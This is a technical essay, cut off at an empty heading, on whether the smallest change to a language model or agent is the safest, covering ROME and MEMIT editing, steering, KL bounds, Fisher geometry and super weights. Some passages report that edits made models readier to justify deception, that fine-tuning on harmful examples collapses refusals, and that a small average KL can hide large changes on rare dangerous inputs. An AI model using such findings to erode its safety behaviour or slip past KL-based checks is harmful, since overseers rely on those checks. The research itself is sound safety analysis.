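# Is the smallest intervention the safest? Minimal change in model editing, steering, fine-tuning, explanation and low-impact agents

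## The assumption that a smaller change is a safer change

Engineers who want to correct, steer, retrain, explain or restrain an AI system usually look for the smallest change that works, because they expect a small change to disturb less of what they want to keep. How far that expectation holds depends partly on what they count as small, which varies widely between branches of AI research.

Correcting a single fact in a language model is the plainest example. Retraining the whole model to fix one error takes a lot of computation and changes much else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs less computation, ROME, which rewrites one matrix in the middle of the model. A model that used to place the Space Needle in Seattle then places it in Paris. ROME chooses the new matrix to disturb the other stored associations as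 little as possible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a work on impossibility results in AI, warns of the temptation to see such edits as "clean, surgical, repeatable".

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten successive ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The edits were trivia, such as giving Tirana, Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Average accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%, and it rose just as far on reworded versions. The edited model averaged 80% on neighbouring facts that should not have changed.

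The team then compared longer, free-form answers from before and after the ten corrections. One language model proposed differences between the two sets. Another used each proposal to guess which version had written an answer it had not seen before, without being told the source. The differences that passed this test included a drift towards Belarus, Albania and the USSR on unrelated prompts, entertainers recast as political figures, and a greater readiness to justify harm or deception. A conventional questionnaire, scored only on the model's "yes" or "no", had shown almost no shift, so the usual tests can miss a great deal. Nobody made the same corrections with a larger change, so we can't conclude from this experiment whether a bigger edit would have done worse.

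### Weights, activations and output probabilities

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, which stay fixed once training ends. The model uses these matrices to process text layer by layer, computing a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer. It uses the final activation to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An engineer can change the weights permanently or change the activations while the model runs. Either change affects what users see only through these probabilities.

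Researchers usually measure the size of a change to weights or activations with a norm, which reduces a list of numbers to a single number. The most common norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a change of 0.3 to one weight and 0.4 to another has norm 0.5. For a matrix, this is called the Frobenius norm. Other norms can rank the same changes differently. Changing one weight by 0.5 and changing a hundred weights by 0.05 each both give a norm of 0.5 under this formula, but the spread-out change is ten times smaller when measured by its largest entry and ten times larger when measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

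Output probabilities need another yardstick, and the standard one is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

in units called nats. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it depends on which of them comes first. Suppose a base model (the model before the intervention) answers a question with A half the time and B half the time, and the altered model answers A 99% of the time. With the base model first, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.61 nats. With the altered model first, it is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), about 0.64.

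The base-first order, often called forward KL, is large when the altered model has nearly stopped doing something the base model did, while reverse KL, which puts the altered model first, is large when the altered model does something the base model almost never did. A commenter on the LessWrong post *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* illustrates this with a one-peaked distribution, which is a bad model of a two-peaked one because it misses a whole class of events. Using a two-peaked distribution to model a one-peaked one is a much smaller error.

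Researchers use both orders of KL divergence. Meng and colleagues put the edited model first in a term that keeps the model's general description of the subject stable. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the pre-edit model first and measures the divergence on random text. The choice of text matters as much as the order. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures KL only on queries that an edit should not affect. A change that is barely detectable on one set of prompts can be obvious on another. When Pope and colleagues compared a model trained to forget Harry Potter with the original, they found no reliable differences using personality prompts but about ten using unfinished sentences from Wikipedia.

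### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change in behaviour, or in the world, that the people intervening did not intend. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot that breaks a vase while taking the shortest path across a room. This is a side effect because the robot could have gone around the vase. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side effect, because the task requires it.

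A side effect in this sense need not be harmful. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that some weak interventions on a model's activations improved its scores on tasks they did not target. Any claim about safety therefore has to concern harmful side effects, and a count of unintended changes does not by itself show how many are harmful.

### Five meanings of "small"

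In knowledge editing, the field that includes ROME, researchers measure the size of an edit by the norm of the weight change. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, to the activations at run time. A small change is then a short vector, or in practice a low multiplier on a fixed one. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples or rewards, may move every weight a little, and a common measure of its size is the KL divergence between the tuned model and the base model.

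Counterfactual explanations tell a person how an input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise, for instance how much higher a loan applicant's income would need to be. They change no system, and a small change here means a short distance between the real input and the imagined one. The danger is that the person gets bad advice. Low-impact agents act in an environment under a penalty for changing it. For them, a small change is one that leaves the world close to an impact baseline, such as the state it would have been in had the agent done nothing.

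### The argument and its premises

People in all five fields rely on some version of the claim that, among the changes that reach a goal, the smallest by some measure has the fewest harmful side effects. This claim, which we call the minimality assumption, follows from four premises.

1. The starting system is acceptable.
2. The measured size of a change tracks how much behaviour changes.
3. The amount of change in behaviour tracks harm.
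4. The smallest change that passes the test also serves the purpose.

Trust in the starting system makes sense when people have tested it and lived with it. A deployed model has a track record that its altered successor lacks, and an agent's surroundings contain many things people value but would never think to list. The trust is misplaced when the starting point has faults. Pope and colleagues also compared a base version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained on the reasoning traces of another model, DeepSeek-R1. On personality prompts, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the blind test, compared with 41 for the ten factual edits. Yet the retrained model rejected harm more consistently and put more weight on honesty. The base model sometimes endorsed harmful stances and entertained deception, so staying closer to it would have preserved more of these faults.

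Calculus gives some support to the link between the measured size of a change and its effect on behaviour. A network's outputs vary more or less smoothly with its weights, so shrinking any given weight change far enough will make its effect as small as one likes. There is also evidence from model editing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gathers earlier findings that link large Frobenius norms to overfitting and weaker generalisation, and excessively large updates to model collapse. But a change in one direction can move the outputs far more than a change of the same norm in another, and the Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction.

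The assumption that bigger changes are more dangerous is most attractive when it seems impossible to list all the dangers. The Alignment Forum page *low impact* describes a hypothetical agent that would avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Its main example is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron long after it is full. Any list of forbidden effects would have to include human values and would probably leave something out, whereas "change less" might have a simple core that an agent could learn. The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* says that with a safe measure of impact, even very intelligent agents with bad goals would do small bad things instead of big ones.

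The size of a change does not determine how bad it is. If an agent paints every car pink, its makers want people to notice the new colour, but they do not want the paint to contain machines that copy themselves. Both are further consequences of completing the task. *Low impact* concedes that sorting them by whether we like them brings back the value judgements that the measure was supposed to avoid. Similarly, in a language model, a new turn of phrase in every answer can move more probability than one changed reply to a rare and dangerous request, even though the changed reply may do more harm.

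People reason that once a change passes the test, anything further adds risk without benefit. That is sound only if the test checks for the right thing. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) notes that editing is meant to give the model new knowledge and keep its beliefs consistent, but in practice an edit replaces the old output with a new one for a particular prompt. A model that has learned that the Space Needle is in Paris should also stop giving directions to it from downtown Seattle. An edit that left those directions unchanged would be small, but it would have failed as a correction. In the ten edits to Llama, accuracy on the edited questions rose by more than 60 points, while accuracy on questions one step removed from them rose only from 57% to 59%.

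### Turning a change down and choosing between changes

"Is smaller safer?" can mean two things. The strength question is whether turning down an intervention reduces its side effects. The ranking question is whether, among different interventions that reach the same goal, the smaller one has fewer side effects.

Weaker steering is usually safer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that raising a steering vector's multiplier from 10 to 40 increased its effect on output probabilities from a KL of 0.019 to 0.303. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that overall performance gets worse whether one adds a steering vector or subtracts it.

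Even if turning an intervention down always reduces its damage, the smaller of two interventions can still do more damage. Suppose intervention A causes one unit of damage per unit of size and needs size 10 to reach the goal, while B causes five units of damage per unit of size and needs only size 4. Both do less damage when turned down, but at the goal A has done 10 units of damage and B, the smaller intervention, has done 20. To rank them, you need to know how quickly damage rises with size for each one and how large each must be to reach the goal.

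Real interventions differ in this way. In the same steering experiment, random directions matched to the chosen vector produced a KL of 0.181 at the multiplier where the vector produced 0.303. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a larger difference between two vectors meant to suppress fabrication, one derived from the end of the prompt and the other from the model's response. At a multiplier of −1, the prompt-derived vector left the model with a perplexity of 7.28 on ordinary text (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), while the response-derived vector raised it to 48.17. Response-derived vectors also steered less effectively. Vectors with equal multipliers can differ in length, so this is not a clean test of norm, but it does show that the multiplier is a poor guide to how much an intervention damages the model.

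A fair ranking test has to compare interventions at the same level of success. A weak intervention has few side effects because it does almost nothing, so a comparison that ignores success will favor weak interventions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the scores of several methods hardly changed when the evaluation required higher text quality, because their steering was so weak that their output already met the stricter standard. Dividing success by side effects does not solve the problem. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), one method for reducing bias had ratios above 7 on two models despite low absolute effectiveness.

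Some comparisons hold size constant instead. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) gives several interventions the same KL budget of 0.1 and compares what each achieves. This is a good test of efficiency, but it cannot show whether the smaller of two successful changes is safer. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses a better design for that question, comparing how much different training methods make a model forget at matched performance on the new task. Yang and colleagues plot a curve of side effects against success for each adjustable method, so readers can compare methods at any level of success.

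Their results also show that it can be hard to say which of two interventions is smaller. On both models they tested, no steering method achieved more than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. A prompt changes no weights and adds no vector, so its size is zero by the measures used for editing and steering, but it can still have a large effect on the output probabilities.

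## What a limit on size does and does not guarantee

For small weight changes, a formula gives the effect on a model's output probabilities in terms of the change's length and direction.

### From weights to output probabilities

Write θ for all of a model's weights in one long list, and Δθ for a change to them. For a given input, the model assigns each possible output y a probability p_θ(y). Expanding the logarithm of that probability around the current weights gives

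$$\ln p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y) \approx \ln p_\theta(y) + g_y^{\top}\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H_y\,\Delta\theta,$$

where g_y lists the slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight and H_y holds the second derivatives. The KL divergence with the base model first is the average fall in log-probability over the base model's own outputs, so it equals minus the average of the last two terms. Probabilities have to sum to one both before and after the change. It follows that the slopes average to zero, which removes the term in g_y, and that the average of H_y equals minus the average of g_y g_yᵀ. What remains is

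$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\!\left[g_y\,g_y^{\top}\right].$$

F is the Fisher matrix. Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight, so a weight that strongly affects the outputs has a large entry. Putting the altered model first gives the same formula, so the order of the two distributions matters only for larger changes.

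In a model with two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), the update (0.1, 0) gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats, and the update (0, 5) gives ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125 nats. The second update is 50 times longer but changes behaviour a quarter as much, yet a rule that capped the norm at 1 would allow the first and forbid the second. Shrinking either update still helps, since halving its length cuts its KL to a quarter. The formula therefore supports a "yes" to the strength question, at least close to the starting weights, but the ranking question can't be answered without knowing F.

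Nobody computes F in full for a large model, because F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimated it one weight matrix at a time, using 100 safe answers and a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. In every layer, a few directions were very sensitive and most were nearly flat.

### Random changes and chosen ones

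If most directions are flat, a small change that points nowhere in particular should do almost nothing. This is the best argument for the minimality assumption, and Springer and colleagues make it exact. For a step of length η in a random direction among n weights, the expected KL is

$$\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)}{2n}$$

plus terms of order η³, where Tr(F) is the sum of F's diagonal entries. The proof rests on symmetry: a random direction has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each axis, so the step meets only the average sensitivity.

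That average can be tiny. A hypothetical model with seven billion weights might have a sensitivity of 100 in 1,000 directions and zero in the rest. A step of length 0.1 along one of the sensitive directions would produce a change of 0.5 nats, while a random step of the same length would produce about 0.00000007 nats, seven million times less.

Springer and colleagues state the theorem as a bound on the loss of a skill, such as refusing harmful requests. To equate this loss with KL, they assume that the base model already performs the skill perfectly. This assumption is a mathematical form of the first premise, that the starting system is acceptable. Without it, the formula still gives how much behaviour changes, but some of that change could be an improvement.

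Experiments with random changes are broadly consistent with the theorem. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and gave the models 80 harmful requests at each step. The models kept refusing while their weights were close to the originals. Further out, refusals dropped as sharply as a step function, although the models still wrote fluent text. Side effects therefore need not shrink steadily as a change shrinks. Once a model has stopped refusing, reducing the change may not help until the weights are back in the range where it refuses.

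Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar flat regions for general knowledge, mathematics and coding when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Inside these regions, the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. They concluded with 99% confidence that adding noise at a level of 0.01 per weight to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, leaves its safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. Across the model's roughly seven billion weights, noise at that level produces a change with a norm above 800.

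They then searched for the most damaging direction for a change of the same length. Even the smallest step they plotted in that direction made every capability they tested collapse. Real training updates, rescaled to that length, fell between the two extremes. The direction of the developer's own further training behaved much like a random one. Ten steps of training on harmful examples gave a direction in which refusals collapsed rapidly but mathematics and coding survived. *AsFT* (2025) describes a similar pattern in safety-trained models, which tolerate large changes along the line joining them to their unaligned versions but only small ones along a harmful direction perpendicular to it.

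Useful updates are likely to differ from random ones. A random step also does nothing to the target. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, an update has to raise the probability of "Paris" on some prompt, so it needs a component in a direction that affects the output on that prompt. Training also builds its updates from slopes of log-probabilities, as F is built, so the updates tend towards directions that affect the model's output on the training text and on anything else it processes in a similar way. F also changes as the weights move, and Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can bend training into safety-sensitive directions that its first steps avoided.

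A limit on the norm can give a guarantee that covers even the worst direction, but only for very short changes. Chen and colleagues consider a system that adds fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight whenever it answers. On any test scored from 0 to 1, a weight change of norm L can lower that system's expected score by at most

$$\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, they established a safety score of at least 0.9 under random noise with σ = 0.003. A sharper version of the theorem then guarantees a score above 0.5 for any change with a norm below about 0.004. The noise has a norm of around 250, so the model tolerates random changes about 65,000 times larger than the worst-case guarantee covers. A change of norm 0.004 spread evenly over the weights would be smaller than the rounding error in the formats that usually store them.

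### When one weight is enough

The most damaging direction can be a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, which raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. When they restored that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the first, perplexity rose only to 6.08. The second change is bigger by the root of summed squares, the sum of absolute values and the largest single entry, so none of these norms would have ranked the two changes correctly by damage.

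Such a weight, called a super weight, sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one. That activation persists through all the later layers and helps hold down the probability of common filler words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

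Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on more models. Zeroing two super weights raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B from 9.59 to 42,024, and zeroing weights at coordinates from the original work made four other models collapse too. In five further models, the team chose weights by magnitude alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one of these models (1.20) exceeded those of OLMo-1B (0.83). Because the two selection methods were used on different models, the five may have super weights elsewhere or none at all. The comparison within Llama-7B is better evidence on this point because it uses a single model.

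The measured damage also depended on the test. The same removal that ruined OLMo-7B's predictions of ordinary text lowered its accuracy on four-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can still pick the most likely of four given answers when it is too damaged to write.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, found a comparable weight in LLaMA-2-13B, in one of the small modules that rescale activations between layers. Resetting it to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity on Chinese text from 5.865 to 83,224, while the same reset applied to two other weights in that module left perplexity at about 5.86. In the 7B model, they found that removing the least important 3% of weights changed perplexity on Arabic text from 6.771 to 6.772, removing a random 3% raised it to 7.895, and removing the most important 3%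 raised it above 127,000. Their importance score multiplies each weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight, so it accounts for the model's sensitivity to the weight, which magnitude alone does not.

Position matters so much because the slope with respect to a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, and each weight's Fisher entry depends on the square of that slope. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the activations at such positions at roughly 1,000 times the typical level, which makes the Fisher entry about a million times larger. Position also affected training. When they trained only 4,096 weights they had ranked as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.18%, though they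 ran this control only once.

These experiments show that the second premise, that measured size tracks change in behaviour, is false whenever size means a norm of the weight change. They do not settle the ranking question, because nobody zeroes a super weight to correct a fact.

### What a small KL rules out

Limiting the KL divergence itself gets around the problem of direction, since KL is already a measure of behaviour. Researchers have compared it with norms as a predictor of forgetting, but some of what it guarantees follows from mathematics alone. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that for any event E, such as "the response contains working exploit code",

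$$|P(E) - Q(E)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats per response gives a bound of √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so no event can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely. If the damage from a response has a maximum, the expected damage can rise by at most a tenth of that maximum. A limit on the norm gives no comparable guarantee at practical sizes.

Ten percentage points mean little for an event that starts at 50% and a great deal for one that starts at one in a million. An exact calculation gives a tighter cap than Pinsker's inequality for rare events. Sorting responses into those that belong to E and those that do not can never increase the KL, so an event that goes from probability μ to probability q requires, with the altered model first, at least

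$$q\,\ln\frac{q}{\mu} + (1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\mu}.$$

With μ at one in a million, this reaches 0.02 nats when q is about 1 in 350. An altered model can meet the cap exactly by making every response of the forbidden kind about 2,870 times likelier and scaling all others down by 0.3%. A service that answers a million requests would then go from one such response to nearly 3,000. The cap also depends on the order of the distributions:

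| Probability under the base model | Pinsker's cap | Exact cap, altered model first | Exact cap, base model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 350 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | 1 in 660 | 1 in 50 |

*Highest probability that an event can reach when the KL is 0.02 nats per response.*

Putting the base model first gives weaker protection for rare events, and sampling makes this worse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a batch of B base-model samples has a probability of (1 − μ)ᴮ of containing no instance of an event with probability μ. For a one-in-a-million event and a thousand samples, that probability is 99.9%. The paper's method trains models to produce a rare event more often in order to estimate the event's original probability. In one case, a penalty computed on base-model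 samples failed to stop the trained model from concentrating on a narrow part of the event. Samples from the altered model are more informative. If it produced the event once in every 350 samples, a thousand samples would contain about three cases, each with a probability ratio in the thousands.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues for using KL divergence rather than total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability. A cap of 0.1 on total variation would let a model give 10% of its probability to something the base model never does. Requiring a finite KL divergence from the altered model to the base model rules this out, because any event with zero probability under the base model must keep zero probability. However, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so for these models a KL cap only limits how much more likely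 an event can become. Raising an event's probability from μ to q requires a KL of roughly q ln(q/μ), and the logarithm grows slowly as μ shrinks. Under a KL cap of about 0.02, an event with a base probability of one in a billion can still reach 1 in 660.

### Adding up over tokens and inputs

A language model writes one token at a time, and the KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs of its tokens:

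$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here y_{<t} is the text written before token t. A KL of 0.02 nats can be a tight constraint or almost none, depending on whether it refers to a response or a token. For a response of 200 tokens, a total of 0.02 nats averages 0.0001 per token. If 0.02 is instead the average per token, the whole response has a KL of 4 nats. Pinsker's bound on the change in probability then exceeds 100 percentage points, so it sets no limit, and the one-in-a-million event can rise to about one in three.

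In this sum, the earlier text is sampled from the model listed first in the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which shows that a KL penalty cannot protect against heavy-tailed errors in a reward, defines the divergence over the situations that the altered model reaches. Measuring it on text written by the base model misses how the two models differ after text that only the altered model would write.

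The guarantee also covers only the inputs used in the measurement. Each set of inputs has its own Fisher matrix. Suppose the matrix from the earlier example, F = diag(100, 0.01), describes a set of everyday questions, and F = diag(0.01, 100) describes a set of dangerous requests. The update (0, 0.1) then has a KL of 0.00005 nats on the everyday questions and 0.5 nats on the dangerous requests. Springer and colleagues make the same point about safety training. If the base model is perfect, as they assume, the damage to a skill equals the KL on the inputs that exercise that skill, and those inputs may be very different from the fine-tuning data.

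Measuring the change across all of a system's traffic does not solve this, because an average can hide a large change on a rare kind of input. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the KL averages 0.02 nats per response across all traffic, it could still average as much as 2,000 nats on the dangerous requests.

A successful correction must exceed any tight cap on KL divergence on at least some prompts. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 99% on a prompt makes KL(altered ‖ original) at least 4.5 nats on that prompt, regardless of the method or how few weights it changes. Anyone who wants an edit with a small KL must therefore decide which prompts should get different answers and which should not, and measure KL separately on each group.

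## Editing one fact with the least change to the weights

ROME, the method used to make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, edits one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT can edit thousands at once. Both date from 2022, and many later editing methods build on their formulas.

### Facts as keys and values

The models that ROME edits alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts. This cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the computation from a run with the name intact. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability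 by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

A feed-forward layer has two matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the first as producing a key, a vector that identifies the subject. The second, W, works like a lookup table that turns the key into a value, a vector carrying what the model associates with that subject. ROME changes only W. It computes the key k for "Space Needle" by averaging over 50 short random texts that end in the name, and then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". The last step is to choose a change Δ so that W + Δ maps k to v.

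### The shortest edit and the gentlest edit

Many different changes to W would do that. ROME picks the one that does least damage to what the layer already stores. Put the existing keys in the columns of a matrix K and their values in the columns of V. ROME assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit to WK = V. A change Δ then raises the total squared error by exactly

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^{\top}), \qquad C = KK^{\top},$$

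which is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's output over all the existing keys. We can call this the disturbance. C is the key covariance, and it is large in directions that the keys often take.

Write r = v − Wk for the change in output that the edit needs. Minimising the disturbance subject to Δk = r is a standard problem. Setting the derivative of its Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = Λkᵀ for some vector Λ, and the requirement Δk = r then fixes Λ. The solution is

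$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

with a disturbance of ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k). If the keys pointed equally in all directions, this would also be the edit with the smallest Frobenius norm.

When the stored keys are larger in some directions than others, the shortest edit and ROME's edit can differ greatly. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, C = diag(100, 1), a key of (1, 1) and a required output change of 1. Any edit whose two entries sum to 1 produces this change. The shortest is (0.5, 0.5), with a norm of 0.71 and a disturbance of 100 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5² = 25.25. ROME's formula gives (0.0099, 0.990), with a norm of 0.99 and a disturbance of 0.99. The longer edit causes about 25 times less disturbance because it puts nearly all of the change on the input where the stored keys have much smaller values.

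This is a counterexample to the minimality assumption if size is measured by the plain norm. If size is the square root of tr(ΔCΔᵀ), the smallest edit is by definition the one that changes this layer's outputs least on these keys. C has the same role here as the Fisher matrix has for output probabilities, but it takes much less compute to calculate.

The assumption that W is already the best fit is a version of the first premise, that the starting system is acceptable. Apart from the fact it corrects, ROME preserves the layer's errors as much as its correct facts.

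How well C protects anything depends on the text used to compute it. Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia. For MEMIT, they used a sample of about 44 million tokens, which took 36 hours to process for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, got similar editing scores from less than 0.3% of that sample, though they did not check whether the smaller sample protects general abilities equally well. A direction that matters for writing code or refusing requests may rarely occur in encyclopedia articles, so C gives it a low weight, and the formula favours directions with low weights. A bigger sample of Wikipedia would not fix this.

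C also ignores differences between output directions. A change of 0.01 is negligible in a direction where activations normally vary by 100, but large in one where they vary by 0.001. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* divides the change in each direction by that direction's normal scale. In several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest scale was more than a million times the smallest, and a single edit often changed many directions by more than their normal scale. These large relative changes are a reason to look for damage but do not prove it, because the analysis does not assume that directions with small scales carry any meaning.

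### How ROME and MEMIT perform

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and with fine-tuning that caps how far each weight can move. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which GPT-2 XL favoured the intended answer. For prompts about similar subjects, such as another physicist, the intended answer is the original one.

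| Method | Edited fact | Reworded | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The cap prevented most of the damage to neighbours, largely as the minimality assumption predicts. But it also nearly halved success on reworded prompts, so the model often learned the new fact only in its original wording. ROME did better on both measures. We can't rank the edits by size without their norms, but choosing the direction of the change evidently worked better than capping its size. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from capped fine-tuning, but also somewhat less fluent, a drawback the automatic scores did not detect.

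MEMIT softens ROME's requirement. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two as versions of one objective, which combines preserving old outputs with memorising new ones. ROME demands the new output exactly, while MEMIT treats any shortfall as an error to weigh against the disturbance. Its update is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the output changes they need, and a scaling factor in C sets how much the old associations count. In the two-input example, this gives an edit half as long as ROME's. It has a quarter of the disturbance but produces only half of the required change.

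MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. The paper cites earlier evidence that smaller weight changes make edited models more robust. If six identical layers each supply a sixth of the change, the norm of the whole edit falls to 1/√6, or 41%, of what it would be in one layer. But the effect on an unrelated fact may not fall at all, because six small disturbances that point the same way add up to the original one. In the paper's own tests, after 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%.

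### When a single edit breaks the model

A fault in ROME provides the clearest evidence that large edits are dangerous. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of the model, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. This happened in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B, or fewer than one edit in 250. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and cut its score on a two-choice test of physical common sense from 75% to 52%, close to guessing. Of two edited copies of Llama 2 that the team compared, the one that collapsed had far larger weight changes than the stable one.

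*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) both traced the collapses to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its code. The formula uses one key throughout, the average over random texts. The code used that average in some places and the key of the subject on its own in others. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive with a single key, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, and dividing by it produces a huge update. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of two.

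In the two-input example, suppose the average key is (1, 1) but the subject on its own has the key (1, −0.005). The denominator is then 0.005 and the edit becomes (2, 200). This edit still produces the required output for the subject's own key, but its disturbance is 40,400 instead of 0.99.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapses involved one-word subjects at the start of the prompt. The first token has no text before it, and its key differs from those of later tokens. Llama 2 avoids this problem because it adds a special token at the start. Its 21 collapses all involved subjects ending in a full stop, and nobody has explained them.

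Using the average key everywhere made the abnormal updates orders of magnitude smaller and stopped the collapses. For GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity among the former collapse cases fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But on the collapse cases, the smaller edits succeeded only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2, compared with over 90% in normal cases. Adding random text before the test prompt raised success to 91–100%, but success on reworded prompts stayed at or below 33%. The collapse cases alone therefore can't settle the ranking question, which requires comparing edits that succeed equally well.

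Gupta and colleagues provide a better comparison, with 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J. The original and corrected code both succeeded on more than 99.7% of edited facts, and the corrected version raised the score for neighbours from 75.8% to 80.6%. On GPT-2 XL, the correction made almost no difference. An abnormally large norm is therefore a useful warning sign, and checking it after each edit could catch many disasters. This doesn't show that the smaller of two normal edits is safer, and ROME's own formula often doesn't choose the smallest edit.

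### What the usual tests miss

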